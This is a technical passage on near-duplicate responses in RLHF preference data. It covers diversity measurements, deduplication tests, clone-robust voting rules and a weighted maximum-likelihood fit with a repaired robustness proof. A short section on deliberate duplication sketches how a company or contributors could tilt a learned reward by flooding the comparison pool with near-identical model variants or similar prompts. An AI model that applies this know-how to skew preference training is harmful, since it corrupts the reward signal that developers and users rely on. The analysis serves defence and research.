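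Labels are expensive, so some developers generate more pairs than they can afford to label and ask annotators only about the most informative ones. Uncertainty sampling, a popular selection rule, picks the pairs whose estimated reward difference is closest to zero. Near-duplicates almost always have similar estimated rewards, so developers who use this rule can spend their labeling budget on pairs that barely improve the reward model.

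Zhao and Jun propose a rule that subtracts the absolute estimated difference from the width of its confidence interval. Both quantities shrink in proportion as the features of two responses move closer together. A pair of near-duplicates therefore scores close to zero, and the rule selects it after pairs of clearly different responses whose order is still in doubt. In one of their synthetic tests, 40 of the 100 pairs had very small feature differences and small reward gaps. The simpler rule, uncertainty sampling, concentrated on those 40, learned little about the others and did much worse than the other methods. Zhao and Jun built the 40 as hard cases rather than as near-duplicates, but near-duplicates would also have small feature differences and reward gaps.

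### How alike the samples are

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured repetition on 100 open-ended requests based on real chatbot conversations, such as one for a social media motto. They tested more than 70 models, 25 of them in detail, and drew 50 responses per request from each at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.9. They converted the responses to embeddings and compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and close to 0 for unrelated ones. For 79% of model-request combinations, the average similarity between two responses was above 0.8. Random pairs from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

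Responses from different models also resembled each other. Their average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair of models. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.81, and two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced the same motto word for word. A candidate pool from many models can therefore still contain near-duplicates. Jiang and colleagues say the causes are unclear and suggest shared data pipelines or training data written by other models as possible explanations. Their measurements do not separate the effect of preference training from other causes.

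Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two sensible answers to the same prompt share a topic, a vocabulary and a format, unlike random pairs of answers to different prompts. This makes the similarity scores harder to interpret. A fairer baseline is the similarity between two answers to the same prompt that express different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues estimated this baseline from the responses of 43 of the original models, once by having a language model label the main idea of each response and once by clustering the embeddings. The median similarity was about 0.70 with the labels and 0.72 with the clusters.

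The next table compares this baseline with another experiment by Jiang and colleagues. They raised the temperature to 2.0 and used min-p sampling, which excludes tokens that are much less probable than the most probable one.

| Pairs of responses to the same prompt | Similarity above 0.7 | Similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs from one model, min-p sampling | 81% | 61% |
| Different ideas, according to language-model labels | 54% | 20% |
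| Different clusters of embeddings | 61% | 32% |

A similarity of 0.8 is therefore weak evidence that two responses are near-duplicates, but the baseline does not explain all of the repetition. If pairs with different ideas exceed 0.8 at the rates in the table, and pairs with the same idea always exceed it, then between 43% and 52% of the pairs from one model would have to share an idea to reach 61% overall. The share would be higher if some same-idea pairs fell below 0.8. This estimate is rough because the baseline mixes responses from many models, and two responses from the same model may also resemble each other in style.

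Schaeffer and colleagues also counted ideas directly. Jiang and colleagues had reported that metaphors about time fell into two groups, rivers and weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues found a river in 90% of the responses from the 43 original models and weaving in only 3%, with many rarer images in the rest. Two responses drawn at random from this set would both contain a river 81% of the time.

Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics tested on 15 newer models. Across all twelve, the most common idea accounted for 48% of the responses that the labelling model could classify, so two random draws would both express it at least 23% of the time.

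These studies don't show whether people would repeat themselves less than language models do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts, but they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions, so they did not use the submissions as a baseline.

Two responses can also share an idea without being clones. One river metaphor may be graceful and another trite, and annotators may strongly prefer the graceful one. Similarity scores and idea labels do not measure how annotators value a response.

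### Sampling candidates that differ

Near-duplicates also take up places that other answers could have filled. Zhang and colleagues studied this with 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four responses to each. Three of the four were written to cover a range of values, with one balanced response and one at each end of a scale. The main scales ran from traditional to secular-rational values, and from survival (economic and physical security) to self-expression. In every country, people's choices spread widely over both scales. All 21 models the team tested leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values in English, and their range covered only 41% of people's scores.

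This limits what a preference dataset can record. Choosing words at random does not necessarily produce responses that express different values. When Zhang and colleagues drew four responses from one model at temperature 1, on average only 15% of the sets contained a traditional answer and 30% contained a survival answer. They also tested temperatures of 0 and 0.5 and found no consistent trend.

Asking a single model to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values" worked better. The researchers call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes similar ones less likely in the same set. It raised the share of sets with a traditional answer to 60% and the share with a survival answer to 53%.

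The team then tested whether the candidate responses affected what a model could learn. They used PRISM's prompts with three sources of candidates: independent samples from one Llama model, PRISM's original responses from 21 models, and negatively correlated samples from the same Llama model. GPT-4o chose the response in each pair that better matched a given value. Models fine-tuned on either of the first two sources beat their original versions on that value only about as often as chance. Models fine-tuned on the negatively correlated samples won around 70–90% of the time. Because GPT-4o both labelled the data and judged the results, the experiment shows how candidates limit what a model can learn from a judge, but not whether people would like the fine-tuned models' responses.

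Zhang and colleagues used negatively correlated sampling to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators. In the first turn of each conversation, three candidates come from this method and the fourth is an ordinary Llama response. Annotators pick one of the four. Similar candidates can split votes in this format, so variety matters more than it does in pairwise comparisons.

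*TaP* (2025), a method for generating preference data, selects varied responses by clustering. It collects one response to each prompt from each of 65 models, which would give 2,080 possible pairs. It then sorts the responses into five clusters and keeps the one nearest the centre of each, except that in the cluster containing GPT-4's response, it always keeps that response instead. Each cluster therefore contributes one response, whether it contains three or forty. But the method always makes five clusters, however many different answers the models gave, so it can put versions of the same answer in different clusters or group different answers together.

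Simpler changes to the prompt also help somewhat. Schaeffer and colleagues reworded a request for metaphors in five ways and tested the rewordings on 15 models. One rewording, for example, told the model to avoid the metaphor that most language models would choose. Every rewording increased the spread of the embeddings. With the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the responses that the labelling model could classify. The number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, and the team did not test whether the responses were good.

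All these methods deliberately change the distribution of comparisons, which also changes average win rates. Diverse sampling lets annotators express preferences that repetitive samples would hide, but it also gives the developer more control over the mix of responses that the learned reward depends on.

### Crowded prompts and crowded datasets

Procaccia and colleagues assume that every pair of responses in the set appears in at least one comparison. Many public datasets are not built this way. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) includes an audit of the training rows of two human preference datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, with ties removed. In both, nearly every response is compared with only one other. A single pair of distinct responses is all there is for 6,764 of 6,765 prompts in HelpSteer2 and 22,112 of 22,756 prompts (97%) in HelpSteer3.

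MultiPref is only a little denser. It has 10,461 pairwise comparisons over 5,323 prompts, or about two per prompt (Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues, 2025, *ResponseRank*). Comparing every pair among four responses would take six comparisons.

When each prompt has only one pair, the mechanism behind the three-response example cannot operate within a prompt. If each response could take any reward, the fit could match every pair's win rate exactly, and no pair would affect another. The same is true when one expert answer is compared with several rejected answers that are never compared with each other. The reward gap between the expert answer and each rejected answer can be set separately, so a duplicate among the rejected answers would not change the other gaps.

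Duplicates can still affect such data because a reward model uses the same parameters for every prompt. Suppose a dataset has one pair for each of many thousands of prompts, with three kinds of answer, and the reward model's score depends only on the kind. If annotators' average preferences among the kinds match those in the three-response example, the fit is the same as if all the pairs belonged to one prompt. The second kind overtakes the first once the third makes up more than about 42% of the candidates. Deleting every pair of same-kind responses would not help, because those pairs do not affect the reward gaps between kinds.

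Near-duplicates can occur within a single prompt, when several of its candidates are versions of the same answer. Such crowded prompts matter most for long rankings and pools. In datasets with one pair per prompt, the main concern is crowded regions, where many prompts have responses that the reward model represents similarly, such as refusals or numbered lists.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that responses to different prompts had an average embedding similarity of 0.111 when the same model wrote them and 0.109 when different models did. The embeddings therefore captured almost nothing of a model's style across topics. An auditor using these embeddings could miss a habit that thousands of responses share, although a reward model could still learn to reward or penalize it.

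Repeated questions can produce near-duplicate responses. Jiang and colleagues found that models reused whole phrases when answering paraphrases of one request, so two prompts with different wording may bring near-identical responses into a dataset. Combining datasets adds to the risk. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) took its general and science prompts from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, to avoid overlap with HelpSteer2's prompts. Its coding and multilingual prompts came from ShareGPT, which is also one of UltraFeedback's sources, so a dataset that merges HelpSteer3-Preference and UltraFeedback may contain the same question twice.

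### Deliberate duplication

The near-duplicates described so far arise by accident, but someone who can add responses to a comparison set can also add near-duplicates on purpose. Procaccia and colleagues briefly mention adversarial manipulation as one reason to want a learning algorithm that tolerates near-duplicates.

One way for a company to exploit near-duplicates is to add variants of a model to the pool that supplies responses. In a pool of 21 models that supply equal numbers of responses, each model contributes about 5% of the candidates. If a company could add 14 near-identical variants of one model, that model and its variants would contribute 15 of every 35 responses, or 43%. This share would be just enough to reverse the order in the three-response example if their answers took the place of the third response. As in that example, the company would benefit from copying a model that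 loses more heavily to its own main product than to a rival's.

People who contribute prompts can also introduce near-duplicates. Procaccia and colleagues note that crowdworkers for Anthropic could talk to its models about any topic they liked, which can leave some topics overrepresented even when everyone acts in good faith. In a dataset with one pair per prompt, a manipulator could submit many different questions that all draw the same kind of response. Checking for repeated responses within each prompt would not detect this.

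The risk that outsiders will deliberately add near-duplicates to a dataset depends on who controls the candidate responses. Outsiders have little opportunity to do this when a developer writes the prompts and samples both responses from its own model. A project that accepts prompts, responses or models from the public has to limit how much any one contributor can add, and it may not know when several contributors are working together.

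### How common clone sets are

None of these dataset papers or similarity studies reports how often clone sets occur in a public preference dataset, the question Procaccia and colleagues left open. The closest thing to a count comes from the HelpSteer audit, which found one row in each dataset that compares a response with itself. The audit covered only rows without ties, so each of these rows records a preference between two identical texts. The count is a lower bound even for exact copies, because it excludes identical pairs that annotators marked as equal.

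The share of ties in a preference dataset doesn't show how many of its pairs are near-duplicates. Kaufmann and colleagues report that 26% of MultiPref's annotations are ties, after they removed pairs with very long responses. But an annotator may choose a tie because two responses say the same thing, or because two very different responses seem equally good.

Counting near-duplicates properly would require sampling candidates as they are for training, then having several annotators compare the two responses in each suspected pair with each other and with the same third responses. HelpSteer3 is poorly suited to this because its developers kept only the three annotations per task that agreed most, which hides some of the disagreement that makes duplicates matter. Community Alignment has at least ten annotators for each of 2,582 prompts, but most of its first-turn candidates were sampled to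 differ. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 judgements on each pair of responses they tested, but even with that many, the standard error of a win rate near one half is 10 percentage points. That is too large to reliably distinguish two equally valued responses from a 60 to 40 preference using a single pair.

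## Identifying and merging near-duplicates

One way to stop near-duplicates from changing the learned reward is to find them before training and treat each group as a single response. The developer has to decide what kind of item to deduplicate, then how to test whether two items match.

### The unit of comparison

Procaccia and colleagues describe three possible units: a response, a prompt-response pair, and the model that wrote the response. The response alone is enough when the dataset covers a single prompt.

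In a dataset with many prompts, the unit to merge has to be a prompt-response pair, because the same text can be a good answer to one question and a poor answer to another. Zhou and Li (2026) built 1,097 such cases for *RMGAP*, a benchmark for reward models. For each task, they generated four responses in different styles, then wrote four prompts, each making a different response the best choice. In one case, a terse, formal definition of armed robbery suits a request for a precise legal definition, while a casual, wordy one suits a safety workshop for teenagers. Merging responses by text alone would mix comparisons from both prompts.

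If each item is a prompt–response pair, two items match only if both their prompts and their responses match. This lets a developer merge duplicates that entered the dataset through paraphrased questions. But annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, so most pairs of items are never compared. Procaccia and colleagues expect similar theoretical results to hold for such data but do not prove them.

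Leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena rank language models by people's votes, so the natural unit to merge is the model. Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency*, point out that anyone can enter a second version of a model with slightly different fine-tuning. A record of which model descends from which may be enough to find these duplicates. However, merging two versions also merges their answers to prompts where the fine-tuning made those answers differ. A single score per model also does little to help policy training, which involves distinguishing a model's good answers from its bad ones.

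### Five tests for a match

The fastest test checks whether texts are identical after normalization. Zhou and Li converted 4,275 prompts to lower case, removed everything except letters and digits, and kept one copy of each identical string, which eliminated 712 prompts. The test takes a single pass and requires no cut-off. However, it misses every rewording, and aggressive normalization can merge texts that differ. For example, "1.5 mg" and "15 mg" both become "15mg", so a medical answer with a tenfold error could be merged with a correct one. A developer who applies this test to responses should keep decimal points, minus signs and comparison signs.

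Word overlap can identify responses that differ only by light edits. The usual measure, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of distinct words that two texts share by the number that appear in either. Two answers of 100 distinct words that differ in one word share 99 of 101, a similarity of 0.98. If the cut-off were 0.8, they would still count as near-duplicates with eleven words substituted. The measure takes little compute, but it misses paraphrases that use different words and weights every word equally.

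Paraphrases can be detected by comparing their embeddings. After removing identical prompts, Zhou and Li embedded the remaining prompts, grouped those with a cosine similarity of at least 0.70, and kept one from each group. This removed another 192 prompts. They used the same threshold as the minimum similarity between a prompt and its paraphrases.

That cut-off is probably too low for responses to the same prompt, which already share a topic. In Schaeffer and colleagues' data, more than half of the response pairs with different ideas exceeded it. They used a different embedding model, and similarities from different models aren't directly comparable, so a developer should calibrate the cut-off on pairs that people have judged. Most of the computation goes into embedding each text once. Comparing the vectors is fast, although 100,000 responses form about 5 billion pairs.

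Mutual entailment, the basis of semantic clustering, compares the claims that responses make. A classifier judges whether each response implies the other, and the two match if both answers are yes. This method needs no distance threshold, though a developer can require a minimum probability from the classifier. Eight responses to one prompt need 56 judgements. Checking every pair among 100,000 responses would take 10 billion, so a developer would first have to narrow the list of pairs with embeddings.

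An entailment test doesn't measure style, which annotators may care about. When Zhou and Li selected their sets of four responses, they kept only those that judges rated at least 7 out of 10 for both consistency of meaning and difference in style. Responses can therefore agree in meaning and still suit different people. Mottoes and poems are also hard to test for entailment because they make few claims.

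The remaining test uses annotators' choices. Exact clones have the same win rate against every opponent, so a developer can compare two responses' win rates and count them as near-duplicates if the rates differ by no more than, say, 5 percentage points. This test measures value directly, but when both rates are near one half, estimating the gap to within 5 points with 95% confidence takes about 770 comparisons per response against each opponent. The public datasets described earlier provide far fewer.

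Two responses can also have identical win rates when annotators have opposite preferences between them. Suppose half the annotators rank three responses x > z > y and the other half rank them y > z > x. Every pair then splits evenly, so x and y have identical win rates, although nobody ranks them next to each other. Berker and colleagues make the same point about majority results, which lose information about individual voters. The standard Bradley–Terry fit uses only the pairwise win rates, so adding y to a dataset that contains x has the same effect as adding an exact copy of x. But merging x and y would treat every annotator's favourite and least favourite responses as the same answer.

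### Answers that differ by one word

Suppose an answer of 100 distinct words includes the claim that a drug is safe during pregnancy, and a second answer differs only by adding "not". The two answers share 100 of 101 distinct words, an overlap of 0.99. Replacing one word with a synonym instead gives 99/101, or 0.98, so no cut-off on word overlap can merge the synonym version and keep the contradiction separate. If "not" already occurs elsewhere in the answer, the two sets of words are identical. Changing a dose from 5 to 50 also gives 0.98.

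Embeddings have a similar weakness. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) notes that "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" have a high cosine similarity. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* (2025) used the embedding model GTE-large-en-v1.5 to compare a reference answer, its negation and a language model's response. The reference answer's similarity to its negation was second only to its similarity to the model's conclusion.

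Before choosing a cut-off, a developer can compare a sentence's similarity to a paraphrase with its similarity to a simple negation. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) uses this comparison to test for what it calls negation blindness. If the negation is closer, any cut-off that merges the paraphrase will also merge the negation.

Merging an answer with its denial badly distorts the reward model's training data. If the correct answer beats some third response 90% of the time and the denial beats it 10% of the time, the merged answer has a win rate of 50% when both have equally many comparisons. The reward model then learns to give the correct answer and its denial the same score as the third response.

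An entailment classifier should catch many of these cases. A safeguard that needs less compute is to block a merge when the two texts contain different numbers or different negation words. This will wrongly separate "not dangerous" from "safe", but leaving a duplicate in the data is usually a smaller mistake than merging two texts with different meanings. Retraining can also improve the embedding models. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* does this with examples of negation and hedging written by a language model.

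### Unlike answers that everyone ranks side by side

Tideman's definition can fail in the opposite way, by grouping very different candidates, because it depends only on the ballots. Berker and colleagues give the example of two extremists at opposite ends of the political spectrum whom every voter ranks at the bottom. No voter places another candidate between them, so they form a clone set. Similarly, an insult and a page of gibberish could form a clone set if every annotator ranked them below all other responses, although a test based on text would not merge them.

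There are good reasons not to merge the two extremists. Voters on each side may strongly prefer their own extremist to the other, and a merged response would have a single reward, which can't represent that preference. Whether the two are clones also depends on the other candidates. If an unpopular but milder left-wing candidate joins, right-wing voters may rank that candidate between the two extremists, who would then no longer be clones. Adding the second extremist also doesn't change the order of the others under Borda, because every other candidate gains one point on every ballot.

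A clone set can matter more when voters rank it higher. In the five-voter Borda election, adding B′ would have made B win even if their texts had been completely different. Merging by text similarity would miss such clones and leave the distortion in place.

If annotators rank whole lists, developers can measure how close two responses are to being clones in Tideman's sense. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) defines two measures, the share of voters who do not rank the pair next to each other and the average number of candidates that voters place between them. The two can differ greatly. In an election with ten voters and 100 candidates, if nine voters rank a pair together and the tenth puts the other 98 candidates between them, the first measure is 0.1 and the second is 9.8.

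Delemazure also calculates that, in any election with $m$ candidates, the first measure averages $(m-2)/m$ over all pairs and the second averages $(m-2)/3$. With four responses, an average pair is separated on half the ballots, so a pair that half the annotators rank next to each other is no closer than average.

Searching for larger groups can take a lot of computation. *Identifying Imperfect Clones in Elections* (Faliszewski, Janeczko et al., 2025) shows that a fast algorithm can find every group that at least a given number of voters rank consecutively. The
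 problem is harder if all voters must rank the group close together but may place up to a set number of outsiders among its members. Deciding whether a group of a given size exists is then NP-complete, meaning that no fast general method is known, though the search remains manageable when that number is small. The difficulty hardly matters for lists of nine responses, because a program can check all 502 groups of two or more, but it could matter for a leaderboard with hundreds of models.

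### Pooling the comparisons

Once a developer decides that two responses match, they can combine the comparisons for both. Suppose the three-response example has 100 comparisons for each pair, and an exact copy of c adds another 100 against a and 100 against b. Pooling gives 200 comparisons between a and c, and a still wins 45% of them. Comparisons between c and its copy carry no information about the group's reward, so the developer can drop them.

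Giving the copy the same label as c is not enough. Ordinary training adds up the loss over individual comparisons, so the pairs that involve c would now count twice as much as the pair of a and b. That produces exactly the same rewards as leaving the copy in, and b still comes first. To remove the effect, each pair of groups has to count once:

$$L(r) = -\sum_{G \ne H} \hat p(G \succ H)\,\log \sigma(r(G) - r(H)),$$

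where $\hat p(G \succ H)$ is the share of comparisons between groups $G$ and $H$ that $G$ wins. In practice, this means dividing the weight of each comparison by the number of comparisons between the same two groups. The fit then returns the original rewards, with a ahead of b.

Procaccia and colleagues define their standard fit in terms of these shares, so in their setting, combining the data for responses with the same features is enough to restore exact independence of clones. On real data, however, the correction gives a pair of groups with only one noisy comparison as much influence as a pair with a hundred.

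### Why a cut-off cannot give robustness

Procaccia and colleagues state that preprocessing cannot make the standard fit robust to approximate clones, because the definition must hold for every tolerance $\delta$. If the developer pools only identical responses, a response a tiny distance from c stays separate and affects the fit almost as much as an unpooled exact copy would. Pooling responses that differ slightly requires a cut-off, which causes new problems.

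Suppose the developer builds each group around a representative and adds every response within a distance of 0.1. Response x is exactly 0.1 from the representative, so it joins the group. A new response x′ is 0.0001 from x but 0.1001 from the representative, so it starts its own group. It then shifts the other rewards about as much as a full copy of the representative would. This happens however close x′ is to x, as long as x′ remains outside the cut-off, so no $\varepsilon$ satisfies the definition.

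Adding a duplicate can also change the average within a group. Suppose x beats an outsider 60% of the time, y beats it 50% of the time, and the two share a group with equal numbers of comparisons. The group's win rate is 55%. Adding a copy of x raises it to 56.7%, even if the copy is exact, unless the developer pools identical responses first. Merging at a positive cut-off can therefore lose the exact independence that simple pooling provides.

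Some clustering methods join two groups whenever any member of one is close to any member of the other. A chain of small differences can then connect very different answers, such as a recommendation and a warning. If the Lipschitz constant $K$ is 2, as in the earlier example, a step of 0.05 changes an annotator's reward by at most 0.1, but twenty such steps can change it by 2, which is enough for a strong preference between the two ends of the chain.

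Building groups around representatives prevents long chains, but a group can still contain dissimilar responses. If two responses each have a cosine similarity of 0.70 to the representative, their similarity to each other can be as low as $2 \times 0.70^2 - 1 = -0.02$. With a cut-off of 0.95, their similarity is at least 0.805. The groups may also depend on the order in which responses are processed. For responses at positions 0, 0.8 and 1.6 on a line and a distance cut-off of 1, starting from the middle gives one group, while starting from either end gives two.

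Voting rules that handle perfect clones correctly have a similar limitation. Delemazure shows that with four or more candidates, the alternative vote, ranked pairs and Schulze's rule are not independent of approximate clones in general, however close to perfect the clones are. But in data from Scottish local elections, small deliberative juries and figure skating competitions, the closer two similar candidates were to being perfect clones, the less likely removing one of them was to change the winner.

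A cut-off may also work well if few pairs of responses lie near it. A developer can check this by plotting the similarities and refitting the rewards at several cut-offs. If the ranking changes, the result depends partly on the choice of cut-off. The alternative is to use weights that change continuously with distance.

### Comparing groups instead of responses

Merging near-duplicates removes redundant responses from data that already have enough comparisons. When every response appears only once, there are too few comparisons to estimate a win rate, so Procaccia and colleagues suggest using broader groups. The developer clusters responses by shared features, treats each cluster as one "meta-alternative", and calculates how often each cluster beats each of the others.

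Suppose a prompt has 300 comparisons between 600 different responses. With three clusters of equal size and random pairing, each pair of clusters gets about 67 comparisons, so the standard error of a win rate near one half is 6 percentage points. With ten clusters, each pair gets about six comparisons and the standard error rises to 20 points. Responses within smaller clusters are more alike, but the win rates between those clusters are much less certain.

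Because public datasets have so few comparisons per prompt, clusters would usually have to span many prompts and group answers by general type, such as refusals. A refusal can be right for one prompt and wrong for another, so the cluster's average win rate may describe neither case well.

Procaccia and colleagues warn that some clusters may still be near-duplicates. If the clustering splits response c in the three-response example into two groups, b overtakes a, just as it did when c had a copy. The result then depends on how finely the algorithm divides each kind of answer. They leave open the effect of different clustering methods.

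Clusters also hide differences in quality among their members. One remedy is composition consistency, a stricter requirement than independence of clones, under which the voting rule must choose the best clone set and then the best candidate within it. Berker and colleagues illustrate the difference with 12 voters, two clones called $a_1$ and $a_2$, and two rivals. The alternative vote eliminates $a_2$ early and elects $a_1$, although nine voters prefer $a_2$ to $a_1$. If the clones first stand as a single candidate, that candidate wins, and a second vote between the clones elects $a_2$.

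A developer could similarly learn one reward for each cluster from comparisons between clusters, then use comparisons within each cluster to rank its members. This would preserve information that pooling discards. Berker and colleagues suggest developing RLHF methods with this property but do not build or test one.

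## Weighting responses by the share of the response space they represent

Merging treats a response as either a duplicate or a separate answer, so a tiny change in its position can switch it from one to the other. Procaccia and colleagues avoid this switch by keeping every response in the data and giving each one a weight, which is small if other responses lie close by and large if none do. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of its two responses' weights. They prove that this method, which they call weighted maximum likelihood, is robust to approximate clones.

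### Dividing the space among the responses

The weights depend on a response space $S$, the set of all feature vectors that the developer regards as possible responses. It needs a finite volume $|S|$, so a box in the embedding space would do. Pick a point $s$ uniformly at random from $S$ and find the observed response nearest to it in Euclidean distance. The weight of a response $y$ is the chance that $y$ is the nearest one:

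$$w(y) = \frac{1}{|S|}\int_S \frac{\mathbf{1}[y \in N(s)]}{|N(s)|}\,ds.$$

Here $N(s)$ is the set of observed responses nearest to $s$, and $|N(s)|$ is its size, which is usually 1. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[y \in N(s)]$ is 1 if $y$ is in $N(s)$ and 0 otherwise. Responses that are equally near to $s$ share it equally, so exact clones always have equal weights. The weights add up to 1.

The Voronoi cell of an observed response $y$ contains the points closer to $y$ than to any other observed response, and $w(y)$ is that cell's share of the total volume. Procaccia and colleagues illustrate this with a unit square and responses at three of its corners, then add a near-duplicate of the response at (1, 1) at (0.9, 1).

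| Response | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
| (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| (0.9, 1) | – | 0.395 |

Before the near-duplicate is added, (1, 0) is the nearest response for the lower right quarter of the square, and a diagonal splits the remaining three quarters evenly between (0, 0) and (1, 1). Afterward, a vertical line at x = 0.95 separates the two near-duplicates, and (1, 1) is the nearest response only for a strip 0.05 wide and 0.5 high.

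The near-duplicates together have a weight of 0.420, a little more than the 0.375 that (1, 1) had alone, because the new response is slightly closer to the rest of the square and takes some area from the other two corners. With the new response at (0.99, 1), the pair's total would be 0.380. The total approaches the original weight as the distance shrinks, but the split within the pair stays very uneven. Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, count that unevenness as a defect.

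### The weighted loss

Weighted maximum likelihood finds the rewards $r$ that minimise

$$L_w(r) = -\sum_{x,y \in \mathcal{M}} w(x)\,w(y)\,\hat p(x \succ y)\,\log \sigma(r(x) - r(y)) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{M}} w(x)\,r(x)^2.$$

The first sum runs over all ordered pairs from the set $\mathcal{M}$ of observed responses. For each pair, $\hat p(x \succ y)$ is the share of their comparisons that $x$ wins, and $\sigma(r(x) - r(y))$ is the share that the rewards predict. The second sum is the regularizer, which penalizes squared rewards, and $\lambda > 0$ sets its strength. If all the weights are equal and $\lambda$ is adjusted for scale, the formula gives the same rewards as the standard fit.

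Multiplying the weights of the two responses in each pair makes the method work for pairwise comparisons. If a response is split into two copies with half its weight each, each copy's comparison with a different response $y$ counts half as much, and the two terms add up to the original one.

The weights in the penalty have a similar purpose. In the standard fit, each copy adds a full penalty term, which is why copying the worse of two responses with rewards 1 and −1 moved both rewards up by about a third. With weights, the response and its copy together add the same penalty as the response did alone, and the rewards stay at 1 and −1.

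The weights also repair the example with responses a, b and c. Suppose each of the three occupies a third of the space. An exact copy of c shares c's cell, so c and its copy have a weight of 1/6 each. The weighted average win rate of a is then

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(0.50) + \tfrac{1}{3}(0.64) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0.45) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0.45) = 0.53,$$

which is what it was before the copy joined. The averages for b and c also return to 0.50 and 0.47. The fit therefore gives the original rewards of 0.12, 0 and −0.12 again, and the copy gets −0.12 like c.

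### Two ways to read the result

At the minimum, the derivative of the loss with respect to each reward is zero. The response's own weight cancels from this condition, which leaves

$$\sum_{y} w(y)\,\hat p(x \succ y) = \lambda\,r(x) + \sum_{y} w(y)\,\sigma(r(x) - r(y)).$$

The left side is the weighted average win rate of $x$, which is the chance that $x$ beats the observed response nearest to a random point in the space. The right side increases with $r(x)$, so the method ranks responses by their weighted average win rates, just as the standard fit ranks them by their unweighted averages.

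Weighting replaces the comparison distribution, which reflects how often a language model produced each kind of answer, with one that depends on the geometry of the response space. The ranking is still a Borda ranking over some mix of opponents. Weighting keeps that mix stable when near-duplicates are added, but that doesn't mean the mix was good to begin with.

The cancellation of $w(x)$ also explains how a response with a tiny weight can have a sensible reward. The weight limits how much the response affects the rewards of other responses, but its own reward depends on the results of its comparisons with them.

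In their second interpretation, Procaccia and colleagues treat the observed responses as a sample from the whole space. They suggest that a developer would ideally fit rewards to comparisons between all pairs of points in $S$. Since annotators have seen only a few of these points, the weighted loss treats each unseen point as though it were the nearest observed response, with the same reward and win rates. A response that stands in for a tenth of the space therefore has a weight of a tenth.

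The accuracy of this approximation depends on the size of the cells. In the square with three corners, the empty corner (0, 1) is at distance 1 from the nearest response. With a Lipschitz constant of $K = 2$, an annotator's reward at that corner could differ by 2 from the reward used in its place, enough to change a 50% win rate to 88%. The error would be much smaller with many responses spread over a small space.

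### Why a near-duplicate changes little

To prove robustness, Procaccia and colleagues compare the fit before and after a new response $x'$ joins the set at distance $\varepsilon$ from an existing response $x$. They move from one fit to the other in three steps and bound the change in the rewards at each step.

1. **Change the weights.** Keep the original responses, but use the weights from the enlarged set, giving $x$ the combined weight of $x$ and $x'$. Only points near the boundary of $x$'s cell change hands, so the weights move by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$.
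2. **Add the copy.** Now add $x'$, temporarily with exactly the win rates of $x$, and split the combined weight between the two. This does not change the rewards at all, for the reason given in the example with c.
3. **Correct the win rates.** Replace the borrowed win rates with those of $x'$. Because each annotator's rewards for $x$ and $x'$ differ by at most $K\varepsilon$, and the logistic function has a slope of at most 1/4, no win rate changes by more than $K\varepsilon/4$.

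In the first and third steps, the loss at any fixed set of moderate rewards changes by at most a multiple of $\varepsilon$, say $C\varepsilon$. But the theorem concerns the rewards that minimise the loss, and these can move further than the loss does. Near its minimum, the loss surface resembles a bowl. Its height rises with the square of the distance from the bottom, at a rate of at least $\lambda w_{\min}/2$, where $w_{\min}$ is the smallest weight. If the new rewards are at most $2C\varepsilon$ above the bottom of the old bowl, their distance from the old rewards is at most

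$$\sqrt{\frac{4C\varepsilon}{\lambda\,w_{\min}}}.$$

This is where the square root comes from. To halve the bound on the change in reward, the near-duplicate has to be four times closer. The bound is also weaker when the bowl is shallow. Making either the penalty or the smallest weight 100 times smaller multiplies the bound by at least 10, because the constant $C$ also grows as the proof's limits on the size of the rewards loosen with smaller $\lambda$ and weights. The constants depend on the set of responses, which Procaccia and colleagues' definition allows.

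The third step has a gap. The published bound divides by the smallest weight in the original set, but both fits in that step use the enlarged set, where the smallest weight can be far lower. In the unit square, for example, the weight of (1, 1) is a quarter of its distance from the near-duplicate beside it. As the two points move together, $\varepsilon$ and $w_{\min}$ shrink at the same rate, so a bound that uses the correct weight never gets small.

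The theorem can be repaired by working from the equation for the fitted rewards. Suppose two fits use the same weights and their win rates differ by at most $\eta$. The response whose reward rises most from one fit to the other has a lead over every other response that does not shrink, so its predicted win rates do not fall. By the equation, its reward can then rise by at most $\eta/\lambda$. The same reasoning bounds the largest fall, and neither bound depends on the smallest weight.

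In the third step $\eta$ is at most $K\varepsilon/4$. A similar calculation covers the first step. Together they show that for every original response $z$,

$$|\hat r'(z) - \hat r(z)| \le \frac{1}{\lambda}\left(2u + \frac{K\varepsilon}{4}\right),$$

where $u$ is the share of the space that passes from other responses to the pair. For a given set of responses, $u$ is roughly proportional to $\varepsilon$ once $\varepsilon$ is small. The change in reward is therefore at most proportional to the distance, which is a stronger result than the square root.

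A weak penalty still makes the bound useless. For the near-duplicate at (0.99, 1) with $K = 2$, the expression in brackets is about 0.015, so the bound is 0.15 if $\lambda$ is 0.1, but 15 if $\lambda$ is 0.001. A strong penalty also has a drawback, because it pulls all rewards towards zero. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the gap of 0.12 between a and b would shrink to about 0.09, although their order would stay the same.

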